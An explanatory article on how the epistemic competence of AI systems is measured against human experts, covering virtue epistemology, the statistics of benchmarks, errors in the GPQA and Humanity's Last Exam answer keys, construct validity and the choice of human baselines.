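# Evaluating the epistemic competence of AI systems against human experts

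## What does it mean for an AI system to be epistemically competent?

The epistemic competence of an AI system is its ability to get things right in a field of knowledge, for example by correctly diagnosing a disease from a case history or putting a sensible probability on an election result. Researchers often judge it by giving the system and professionals in the field, such as doctors or chemists, the same problems and comparing their answers. The comparison matters because people already take advice from these systems on medicine, law and science, often without being able to check it. It is harder to do well than it looks, because a system can reach a right answer in ways that don't help it with the next question.

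Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to continue a text plausibly, one fragment at a time. Further training teaches them to answer questions and follow instructions. They store what they learn about the world in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and users can retrieve much of it by asking questions (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*). Many current systems also search the web, run code, or write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

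Researchers usually measure epistemic competence with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another or with people. It can be as simple as a few hundred multiple-choice questions with an answer key. A system's accuracy on such a benchmark is the fraction of questions it answers correctly.

### From a score to a reason for trust

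If an AI system scores 84 percent on a medical benchmark and a group of physicians scores 80, the system did better on that test. The scores alone don't establish that it is more reliable than physicians in medicine, or that a patient should trust it over a physician. A newspaper may well report that AI now beats doctors, a headline that combines all three claims.

Inferring an AI system's competence in a field from its test score is partly a statistical problem. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework that separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the framework, illustrates the difference with results from 22 language models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions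 in biology, physics and chemistry, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Suppose a system answers 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly. If only those questions matter, the only uncertainty is whether the system would give the same answers on another run. If they stand in for a larger body of questions, the choice of questions adds uncertainty too. Each answer scores 1 or 0, so the standard deviation of the scores is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. The standard error of the average is 0.4/√200, or about 0.028, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 74.5 to 85.5 percent. A score of 84 percent lies inside it. Giving the system and the human experts the same questions usually narrows the uncertainty about the gap between them but does not remove it. The calculation also treats the questions as a random sample of the field, which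 exam questions rarely are. Exam writers prefer cases that fit on a page and have one defensible answer, and real patients' cases often don't meet those conditions.

Reliability is the tendency to be right across the questions of a field, and to be right again when the same question is repeated. An average score can hide differences in both. NIST found that a set of models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks, one made of word problems about simple tables and the other of arguments to classify as valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent from run to run on any single question, but they found some questions much harder than others. On the arguments, difficulty varied less between questions, but the models were less consistent on each one. A user who has only the average cannot tell these patterns apart, and they call for different precautions.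 Asking again may expose an inconsistent answer, but it will not expose a mistake that the system makes every time.

Marchal and colleagues set three conditions for trusting an AI system. It must be competent, it must lay out its grounds in a form that others can check and refute, and it must show certain intellectual virtues, such as honesty about the limits of its knowledge. An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed in a field than a person that she has reason to defer to it. Whether she should treat an AI system as one also depends on what she already knows and whom else she could ask.

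### The archer

Marchal and colleagues define epistemic competence broadly, as an ability to understand and evaluate knowledge in different domains. A narrower definition is easier to use when comparing AI systems with experts. On this definition, competence is a stable ability to answer correctly across a stated range of questions and conditions. Answers that are right by luck don't show this ability, and the philosopher Ernest Sosa gave the best-known account of how to exclude them.

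Sosa pioneered virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities of the person who has it. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, an overview of his work, traces the idea to a 1980 paper and the now standard comparison with archery to a 2007 book. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots with skill, and apt if it hits *because* the archer shot with skill. A shot can be accurate and adroit but not apt if it hits by luck. Greco, in a review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations*, retells the standard case, in which a skilled archer shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back toward the target.

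Sosa treats a judgment as the same kind of shot, aimed at truth. In an interview with Marshall (2016), *The Virtue Epistemologists*, he allows that an aim can be merely functional rather than conscious, as when our perceptual systems represent what is around us. This leaves room to apply the scheme to a machine without first settling what, if anything, goes on in its mind.

A multiple-choice question with five options describes a patient who has been tired for months and has lost weight. Her skin has darkened, her blood pressure is low, and her blood contains too little sodium and too much potassium. Three AI systems correctly answer Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, and get full marks. The first connects the darkened skin and the salt imbalance with the adrenal glands, and would do as well with the next patient. Its answer is apt, meaning that it is correct because the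 system is competent. The second cannot tell the options apart and picks one at random, which gives the right answer one time in five. The third reproduces the answer from its training data, which included this exact case. Researchers call the presence of test questions or answers in training data contamination. If the blood results were changed to point to a different disease, only the first system would be likely to change its answer for the right reason.

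The example of the two gusts also has a medical version. A system diagnoses Addison's disease by reasoning faultlessly from another patient's laboratory results, and both patients happen to have the disease. Its diagnosis is accurate and adroit, but not apt.

Memory is a competence too, even when a system is recalling a leaked answer. A physician who remembers from a textbook that Addison's disease darkens the skin has not cheated. Her competence has a wider range than the contaminated system's, because the fact she remembers applies to many patients, while a memorised case applies only to that case. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make the same point about arithmetic. A model that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, since it could not handle a sum missing from the table. A model with a general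 procedure would be, even if no human adds that way. In the interview with Marshall, Sosa gives a similar example of an archer who shoots only at targets a foot away, and whose competence is therefore very reliable but unimpressive. Anyone who calls an answer apt must therefore say which competence they mean. For an exam, it is normally the ability its makers say it measures.

Apt answers are difficult to tell from the other kinds in practice. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restates five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models. It describes how to test a model against the definition from virtue epistemology as an open question.

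Competence also includes knowing when not to try, as archery shows. A competition archer must shoot when their turn comes, but a hunter can wait for a better target. On Sosa's view, the hunter can go wrong by taking a shot that is too unlikely to succeed or by passing up one that would have succeeded reliably enough. An exam that gives no credit for "I don't know" puts everyone in the competition archer's position, so they may as well guess. Medicine is closer to hunting, because an oncologist who is unsure can order another scan. A comparison that forces an answer to every question therefore fails to measure part of what patients rely on in both doctors and AI systems.

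### Skill, shape and situation

Even a good archer can miss in the dark, so Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts. Greco illustrates them with a driver. The seat is the skill itself, meaning the dispositions that make someone a good driver even while asleep. The shape is the driver's present condition, such as being awake and sober. The situation is the driver's surroundings, such as a sound road in decent weather.

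Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, applied this to a self-driving car, with the learned driving skill as the seat, tyres and fuel as the shape, and traffic and weather as the situation. Applying it to a language model takes more guesswork. The seat is presumably the trained parameters, which stay the same between conversations. The shape might be the state in which the model runs on a given occasion: its operator's standing instructions, the length of the earlier conversation, and how much computation it may spend before it answers. The amount of computation can decide the result. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which the same model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when it could write out more intermediate reasoning. The situation would include the wording and language of the question, the available tools, and whether the case notes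 contain what a competent reader would need. It would also include the date, since a model without web access is badly placed to advise on a drug that came out after its training ended.

It is debatable whether a search engine is part of a model's situation, like the road for a driver, or part of its skill. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, includes the use of outside apparatus and data banks in a human expert's know-how, which suggests that a system's skill at searching should count in its favour. The classification matters little as long as whoever reports a score also reports the conditions. It matters more which conditions are the proper ones. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa thinks this depends partly on the conditions under which a society values good performance, so we rate eyesight in good light and in sober people. Language models are too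 new for society to have settled on such conditions. A developer can publish the score that a model reached with a very large computing budget while customers use it with a small one, and the scores under both budgets will be true of the same parameters.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence from performance. Performance is what a person or system does on a given occasion, and it may show more or less than their competence. The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work on language. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails from nerves. They complain that researchers who study language models readily suspect that a model has passed a test without the relevant competence, but seldom consider that a model may have failed despite having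 it.

In one experiment, for example, people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better. The earlier result was therefore an unfair comparison of competence, even though it reported performance correctly.

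Other cases are less clear. Language models did well at puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver must change another string in the same way. Critics then repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet, saw the scores fall, and concluded that the models had no general competence at analogy. The original researchers replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly unless they could run code. Both sides accepted the scores but disagreed about whether counting is part of the ability being tested or a separate skill that the test also requires.

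If a model's defenders can blame any failure on an awkward prompt, no result will ever count against its competence. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the test conditions beforehand. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and would do so by more than coincidence. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends heavily on which conditions count as appropriate. For a hospital, they are the conditions on its own wards. A competence that appears only under a specialist's tuned prompt is of little use to a night-shift doctor typing in a hurry.

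Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, because an internal state can represent the world without being a belief, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues. Most tests of competence do not require settling this dispute, because they need only a model's answers and its stated confidence.

### Who counts as an expert

Comparing AI systems with human experts also requires a definition of an expert, and Goldman's has two conditions. The first is that an expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. This is not sufficient, because if nearly everyone is full of false beliefs about a subject, someone who avoids a few of them does better than most people but is still not an expert. The second condition is therefore an absolute threshold, which requires an expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs about the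 field. Goldman admits that this threshold is very vague.

Goldman's expert has a stock of facts and can also apply them to new questions. The system with the leaked diagnosis failed to meet this second requirement. Goldman also distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, and recruiting a study's "experts" by job title checks something closer to reputation.

Goldman also distinguishes between a field's primary and secondary questions, which is useful for assessing systems that learn from text. Primary questions are the ones researchers in the field want to answer, such as whether a drug works. Secondary questions concern the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone could know the literature thoroughly and still be largely wrong about which drugs work. Goldman calls such a person an expert only in a weak sense, and a language model that summarised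 every trial correctly but drew the wrong conclusion would be an expert in at most that sense.

Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* instead identifies experts by their ability to advance their discipline. By that standard, a high mark on an exam with known answers is weak evidence of expertise, for a person or a machine. But Goldman's two tests fit the comparisons researchers usually make, and the absolute test is easy to forget. It matters in fields where the recognised experts do little better than chance, because a system could beat all of them and still know too little for anyone to rely on.

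## How do expert-level exams work, and can their answer keys be trusted?

The simplest way to compare an AI system with human experts is to give it an exam that experts have written. Each question has one accepted answer, so a program can do the marking. Exam writers want questions that only a specialist can answer, but the harder a question is, the fewer people can tell whether its official answer is right.

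GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are two of the best-known expert-level exams. GPQA paid other specialists to answer every question before accepting it. Humanity's Last Exam relied much more on a filter that kept the questions AI models got wrong, and this filter also let in many questions whose answer keys were wrong.

### The making of GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) appeared in November 2023 and contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to Steel's *General reasoning benchmark*. GPQA's lead author, David Rein, later explained on an NYU website how his team made it.

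A specialist writes a question in their own field. A second specialist in that field tries to answer it and comments on it, and the writer revises the question once. A third then tries the revised version. Finally, three skilled people from outside the field try it with unrestricted web access. The specialists earned almost $100 an hour on average. The outsiders spent more than 35 minutes on each question, partly because the team offered large bonuses for correct answers. The process cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary.

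If specialists who did not write the question arrive at the writer's answer, that answer is probably right. The question is probably too hard to answer just by searching if clever outsiders still fail after half an hour with a search engine.

Specialists chose the question writer's answer 65 percent of the time across all the questions Rein's team collected. The team read the specialists' explanations and found that in a quarter of the misses, the specialist had acknowledged or described a mistake they had made. Discounting those mistakes, which make up about 9 percent of all answers, raises the figure to 74 percent. The outsiders reached 34 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

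The remaining 26 percent is hard to interpret. In some of those cases the key was wrong or the question ambiguous, and in others the specialist was wrong without noticing, since two people in the same subfield can know quite different things. The 65 percent therefore reflects both the experts' knowledge and the quality of the questions, and we can't separate the two from that number alone. Rein treats 26 percent as an upper limit on the share of bad questions, so a model that scores above 74 percent on the full collection may be getting better at something other than science.

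### Two expert scores on the same questions

Most published results come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. At least two of the three outsiders also had to get it wrong, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard of model scores.

LabIndex, an online directory of benchmarks, puts expert accuracy on Diamond at 81.3 percent. That figure is inflated because the same specialists' answers decided which questions were included. At least one specialist answered each Diamond question correctly, so their average score could not have fallen below 50 percent, however little they knew. If the figure averages two specialists per question, both were right on about 63 percent of the questions and only one was right on the other 37 percent (0.63 + 0.37/2 ≈ 0.81).

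OpenAI got a lower figure when it recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for its September 2024 test of its model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 outscored them. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, which quotes press coverage of the launch, gives the scores as just under 70 percent for the experts and 78 percent for o1.

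| Who answered | Which questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA's specialists | All questions collected | 65% |
| GPQA's specialists, discounting mistakes they recognised | All questions collected | 74% |
| GPQA's specialists | Diamond | 81% |
| OpenAI's recruited experts | Diamond | Just under 70% |
| Skilled outsiders with web access | GPQA | 34% |

So o1 scored higher than OpenAI's experts but lower than GPQA's own. The lower baseline is the fairer one here because nobody chose the questions by looking at those experts' answers, though it also depends on whom OpenAI recruited and how hard they tried. Expert scores are also sometimes attributed to the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which reports independent tests of models, lists 65 percent as the experts' score on Diamond, but that is their score on the whole GPQA collection. Comparing it with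 a model's Diamond score overstates the model's lead by several points.

### Scores above the ceiling

The best AI systems now outscore human experts on GPQA, whichever baseline is used. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when GPQA came out, and GPT-5.2 scored 92 percent two years later, according to OpenAI. In autumn 2026, the top score on GPQA Diamond at Artificial Analysis was 96.3 percent, by GPT-6 Astra. The test is saturated, meaning the best systems all score too close to the maximum for the results to show which is better. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it.

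A score of 96 percent may even be too high. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that about 8 percent of Diamond questions may be invalid. That would be about 16 questions. A model with 96.3 percent misses only about seven. Even if all seven misses fall on invalid questions, the model has matched the official answer on nine others, where random guessing would match about four of the 16. Either fewer questions are bad than the estimate suggests, or the model tends to give the answer that the writer had in mind even when the question is faulty. (It may also have seen some of the questions in training.)

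Rein expected something like this. One physics question in GPQA applied a technical term to a quantum state when the term describes a process that acts on states, and it also contained a wrong formula. A specialist could still find the official answer by eliminating the options that broke general rules. Guessing what a muddled question-writer meant is a useful skill, but the exam's makers wanted to measure knowledge of physics. In Sosa's terms, such an answer may be an apt guess about the writer without being an apt answer about physics.

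### A filter that keeps what models get wrong

As scores on GPQA and older exams rose, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI set out to build a harder one, which they called Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), they and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in more than a hundred subjects. Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the questions. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a short exact answer.

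Contributors submitted a question with an answer and a written solution. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, then attempted it. A short-answer question advanced only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could advance if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve these questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. From a $500,000 prize pool, the organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

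The filter guaranteed low initial scores: GPT-4o got 2.7 percent and o1 got 8.0 percent. HLE's makers describe a marked gap between the models and the "expert human frontier", but concede that the low scores are partly by design. Nobody knows how the same models would have compared with experts on the questions the filter removed. Selection lowered the models' scores on HLE and raised the specialists' scores on GPQA Diamond, because each exam's questions were selected using the answers of the group whose scores were affected. HLE's makers also published no score for a group of human experts taking the exam.

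Worse, the filter let through questions for which the contributor's official answer was wrong, because a model that gave the true answer was marked as having failed.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them, or 5 percent, have wrong keys. The models answer 80 percent of the 950 sound questions correctly, so the filter removes 760 of those and keeps 190. On the 50 questions with wrong keys, no model's answer matches the key, so the filter keeps them all. Of the 240 questions that remain, 50, or about 21 percent, have wrong keys. The share rises because the filter removes only sound questions.

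In general, if a share *e* of submitted keys is wrong and the models answer a share *a* of the sound questions correctly, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

This method produces a worse exam as the models improve. With *e* at 5 percent, the result rises from about 10 percent when the models can answer half of the sound questions to 51 percent when they can answer 95 percent of them.

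The example's starting figures are plausible. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that about 5 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, are invalid, and research-level questions are surely harder to write correctly. In the example, 24 percent of submissions survive. For HLE, the figure is 19 percent (13,000 questions out of 70,000 attempts), but the two are not strictly comparable because HLE contributors could alter a question and try again.

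The example assumes that no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Some will when the mistake is common, which slightly lowers the final share of wrong keys. Careful checking after the filter lowers it much more. If reviewers caught half of the 50 wrong keys, 25 would remain among 215 questions, or about 12 percent. However, HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes.

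### Auditing the answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post that quotes the audit at length, reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29 percent of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) says that FutureHouse ran its own agent over 321 text-only questions and also brought in outside specialists. About half of the answers had support in the literature, and the verdict on roughly a fifth depended on how one read the question.

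One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it would be a solid, and that papers on Earth's noble gases don't count it as part of terrestrial matter. It also called the question trivia. According to another answer, adult snakeflies, which are predatory insects, have been seen feeding on nectar, but the auditors could find no good source for this. FutureHouse blamed the incentives, which gave contributors a reason to write trick questions that would defeat a model. Some contributors seem to have got the answers wrong themselves.

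HLE's makers responded with their own review of a subset of the biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts looked at each question, and its original author could reply. The review found an expert disagreement rate of about 18 percent. Counting every question to which at least one reviewer objected would have raised the rate to 25 percent, so the counting rule explains much of the difference from FutureHouse's 29 percent. The makers estimate a rate of 15.4 percent for the whole public exam, after recruiting students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full.

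They also defend some of the disputed answers. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the question and that the other reviewers had missed. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can hardly check. This is a reasonable argument that the disputed answers could be true, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust the key, because other people have little evidence for an answer that only its contributor can verify.

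*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of all 2,500 questions by a team at Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times as a cross-check, and the team's own experts made the decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the faulty ones, which yielded 1,143 revised questions, and 689 remained uncertain. Some of the revised questions needed corrections only to the written solution, but others had plainly false keys. In a medical case about complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, the official answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, and the corrected one places it in the midbrain, where that nerve begins.

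The team then tested models on both versions. On the questions with a repaired problem or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 19 to 49 percent. Other models gained between 30 and 40 points. Over the whole exam, which included many unchanged questions, the gains were about 8 to 12 points. Wrong answer keys had also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because correct answers given with high confidence were marked wrong.

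These gains probably overstate somewhat the damage done by the faulty questions. Models helped to find suspect questions and propose repairs, so where the experts were unsure, a repaired key may be biased toward answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output only as supporting evidence and had human experts make the final decisions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The corrections would be more convincing if specialists who had never seen a model's answer reached the same ones.

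The order of the models on the whole exam hardly changed after the repairs, so anyone who used the original HLE only to rank systems was not badly misled. But a comparison with human experts also depends on how high a system scores. If 15 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a candidate who answers every question correctly will score about 85 percent and appear not to know the rest.

Expert-written exams can contain many errors even in mathematics, where answers are about as objective as they get. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors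 in 42 percent. Such errors can go unnoticed because a typical problem takes a researcher several hours, and few people will spend that long checking someone else's problem.

Checkers can use statistics to choose which questions to examine. If strong models miss a question that weak ones get right, for instance, the answer key is worth rechecking. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that flags questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. Human experts examined the questions it ranked highest across nine benchmarks and found that up to 84 percent were flawed.

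### What exams leave out of expertise

Even if an exam's answer key is perfect, a high score shows only that the system can answer those questions. The exam's makers usually claim to measure something broader, such as scientific reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe intelligence or shyness directly, so their conclusions depend on how well their tests measure these traits.

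Most benchmarks for language models do not make this case very well. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53 percent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32 percent compared models with a human baseline, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

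Exams written for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for language models. Contestants sit AIME, an American mathematics competition, without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would handle larger numbers. A human exam also rarely repeats a question in different words, because a person who can answer one version can usually answer the other. Language models can be sensitive to such changes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing a name in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

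A standard way to check construct validity in psychology is to see whether scores correlate more strongly between tests of the same ability than between tests of different abilities. This is harder to do with language models, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns analyzed benchmark results with the statistical method psychologists use to find the abilities behind human test scores, and found a single dominant factor that seemed to be little more than a proxy for model size. Scores on two exams can therefore rise together as models grow, even if the exams measure different things. Kearns's own method accounts for size separately, and its estimates of ability predict scores on new benchmarks better than those of an earlier approach that used benchmark scores but not size.

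A chemist with a doctorate who does well on GPQA has usually also spent years in a laboratory, deciding which experiments were worth doing and finding out why they failed. GPQA doesn't test those skills, but a human candidate's score can indicate them, because the same training produces both the skills and the knowledge needed for the exam. A language model may have the knowledge without the skills, so its score can be a poor measure of whether it can do a chemist's job.

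OpenAI's *FrontierScience* tests models on science olympiad-style questions and on parts of research projects that graders mark against a detailed scheme. GPT-5.2, which scored 92 percent on GPQA, scored 77 percent on the olympiad questions and 25 percent on the research tasks. The two parts differ in difficulty and marking, so the gap does not reflect research skill alone, and newer models may have narrowed it. Still, the result shows that predicting a model's research score from its exam score can be badly wrong.

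The makers and users of these exams often say this themselves. OpenAI wrote that o1's result did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects". HLE's makers prohibited open-ended questions and say that a high score alone would not suggest that a system could do research on its own.

### Why exams are still worth setting

Once an exam has been written, giving it to a model costs very little. A model's answers to all 198 Diamond questions come to around a million tokens, the fragments of text by which companies price a model's output. At the prices Vals AI lists, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would cost about $19. A specialist who spent 15 minutes on each question would need about 50 hours and, at GPQA's rates, would earn nearly $5,000.

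These exams are also repeatable, so anyone with access to the model can run the test again and check the developer's reported score. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with results from its independent runs and found that most matched closely. Vals AI lists 138 results on the same 198 questions, ranging from 27 to 95 percent. It would be difficult to get a comparable record from panels of human judges because their membership and standards change.

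The scoring is objective in a limited but useful sense. A program compares each answer with a key, so a confident tone or a famous company's name doesn't affect the score. The key may contain errors, as HLE's did in many places, but each error is in writing and attached to a particular question, so an outsider can find it. That is why FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit HLE. A judge's bad reason for preferring one essay to another is much harder to discover afterwards.

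Good exams may be getting harder to make. GPQA lasted about two years before models saturated it, a lifespan that Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* attributes to the effort and money that went into the questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that it no longer works to build benchmarks from tasks that are text-only, easy to mark, short enough for an expert to finish in a few hours, and still done better by experts than by machines. It suggests dropping at least one of these conditions, for example by setting longer tasks or having human judges mark the answers, but not abandoning tests of reasoning. When a system fails at a long practical job, a short question with a known answer is still a good way to find out whether it couldn't reason through a problem or went wrong in some other way.

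## Who represents the human experts, and under what conditions?

A claim that an AI system beats human experts depends on an expert baseline, which is the score a specified group of experts achieved on the same tasks under specified conditions. Researchers must choose which experts to recruit, how many, how much time and pay to give them, what they may look up, and whether they may practise first. They must also decide whether the system has to beat the average expert or the best one. These choices can reverse a result. On the same 198 GPQA questions, o1 beat one group of experts and lost to another.

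Readers can allow for such choices only if researchers disclose them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for the reports that AI developers publish about their models. They drew it up for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents, but its criteria for baselines would suit any field. If a developer compared the model with people, the report should

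- describe the people and how the developer recruited them;
- give statistics on their performance, and describe any differences between their test and the model's;
- describe how the developer elicited their performance, which would naturally include instructions, time and incentives.

If the developer tested no people, it should explain in the report why a human baseline would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues wrote these criteria partly because some reports place a model above the human average without defining which humans that average covers. The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could recruit three of its own interns as experts, disclose this, and fully meet the first criterion.

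### Who takes the test

Mercor, a company that pays professionals to help train AI models, hired 12 accountants for a comparison it published in October 2026. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes four scenarios in which an accountant closes a company's books at the end of a month. The accountants had to find the right figures in the company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Their scores averaged about 37 percent and ranged from 0 to about 90, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes on each.

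Chance in who took part can't explain a gap of 63 points, even with a sample of only twelve accountants. If every accountant had scored either 0 or 90, the widest spread possible given their range and their mean of 37, the 95 percent confidence interval for their mean would still end at about 66.

It is less clear whom the 12 accountants represent. Barton calls them junior, but all were licensed certified public accountants, with an average of about five and a half years of experience. The task writers had predicted a score of 30 percent for a junior accountant and 55 percent for a mid-level one. The participants therefore did slightly better than predicted if they were junior, and much worse if they were mid-level.

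The tasks were also unusual. Mercor simplified them from its benchmark APEX-Accounting, whose writers had originally set out to create tasks that AI models would fail. To do this, they added realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that build on one another, so a single overlooked number can ruin a score. An accountant who scores 37 percent on such a task does not get 63 percent of her ordinary work wrong, where she could also ask a colleague and would know the company from previous months. One of the task writers concluded that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results."

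Barton makes most of these points and says that the results don't make accountants replaceable, because the tasks tested what models do best, such as following detailed instructions, and left out skills like talking to clients. Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data made by experts. Fortune (2026) reports the company's figure of 30,000 contractors hired in the previous year. A finding that existing tasks are too easy for models is good advertising for a firm that can supply harder ones. This isn't evidence that the numbers are wrong, and Mercor had designed the study to measure how much AI helps accountants, an aim it had to drop because the models scored perfectly on their own. But the same company chose the people, the tasks and the scoring, so an independent repeat with more senior accountants would be more informative than a larger sample of the same kind.

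### The average expert and the best one

Suppose five experts score 55, 65, 70, 75 and 85 percent on a test, for a mean of 70. The scores differ from the mean by 15, 5, 0, 5 and 15 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 500. Dividing by four, one fewer than the number of experts, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 11.2. Dividing that by √5 gives the standard error of the mean, which is 5 points. With only five experts, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from about 56 to 84.

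A model scores 78 on the same test, which is eight points above the experts' mean, inside the interval, and seven points below the best expert. Its developers can report that it outperformed, matched or fell short of the experts, depending on which comparison they choose.

The interval gives the likely range for the average score of the wider group of experts whom the five represent. The model's score of 78 lies inside it, so the wider group could well average 78 or more. Testing more experts would narrow the interval. With 11 experts and the same mean and spread, its upper end would be about 77.5, just below the model's score.

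Comparing the model with the experts' average does not show how often it would beat an individual expert. One of the five experts scored above 78, and about a quarter of all experts would if their scores follow a bell curve with this mean and spread. A patient seeing one doctor may care more about how often the model would beat an individual doctor than about the profession's average.

How hard it is to beat the best expert depends on how many experts took the test, because the best score in a larger group is usually higher even if its members are no better. For experts like these five, the expected best score rises with group size as follows.

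| Experts tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70 |
| 2 | 76 |
| 3 | 79 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 10 | 87 |
| 24 | 92 |

A model that scores 78 would beat the expected best of two experts and lose to the expected best of three. Any best score is also partly luck, because the top scorer has often done better than they usually would. The same applies to a model if its developer runs it ten times and reports the highest score.

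*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the best expert as its standard for experimental research taste, meaning skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results. Its eight tasks are AI research problems, such as choosing text to train a language model on. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave each task to at least two of them. Each researcher was also paid to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

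Experts and models then worked under the same rules. They only described the experiments they wanted, and the same separate AI agent wrote everyone's code, ran it on a single graphics processor and reported the results, so that a model could not win just because it programs faster. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

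They express the outcome as a compute multiplier, where compute means processor time. The multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's hours to reach the same score, which is the lower of their two final scores. Whichever finished with the lower score is counted as taking the full 40 hours, and the other as taking the hours it needed to first reach that score. If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes below the expert, and the expert reached the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

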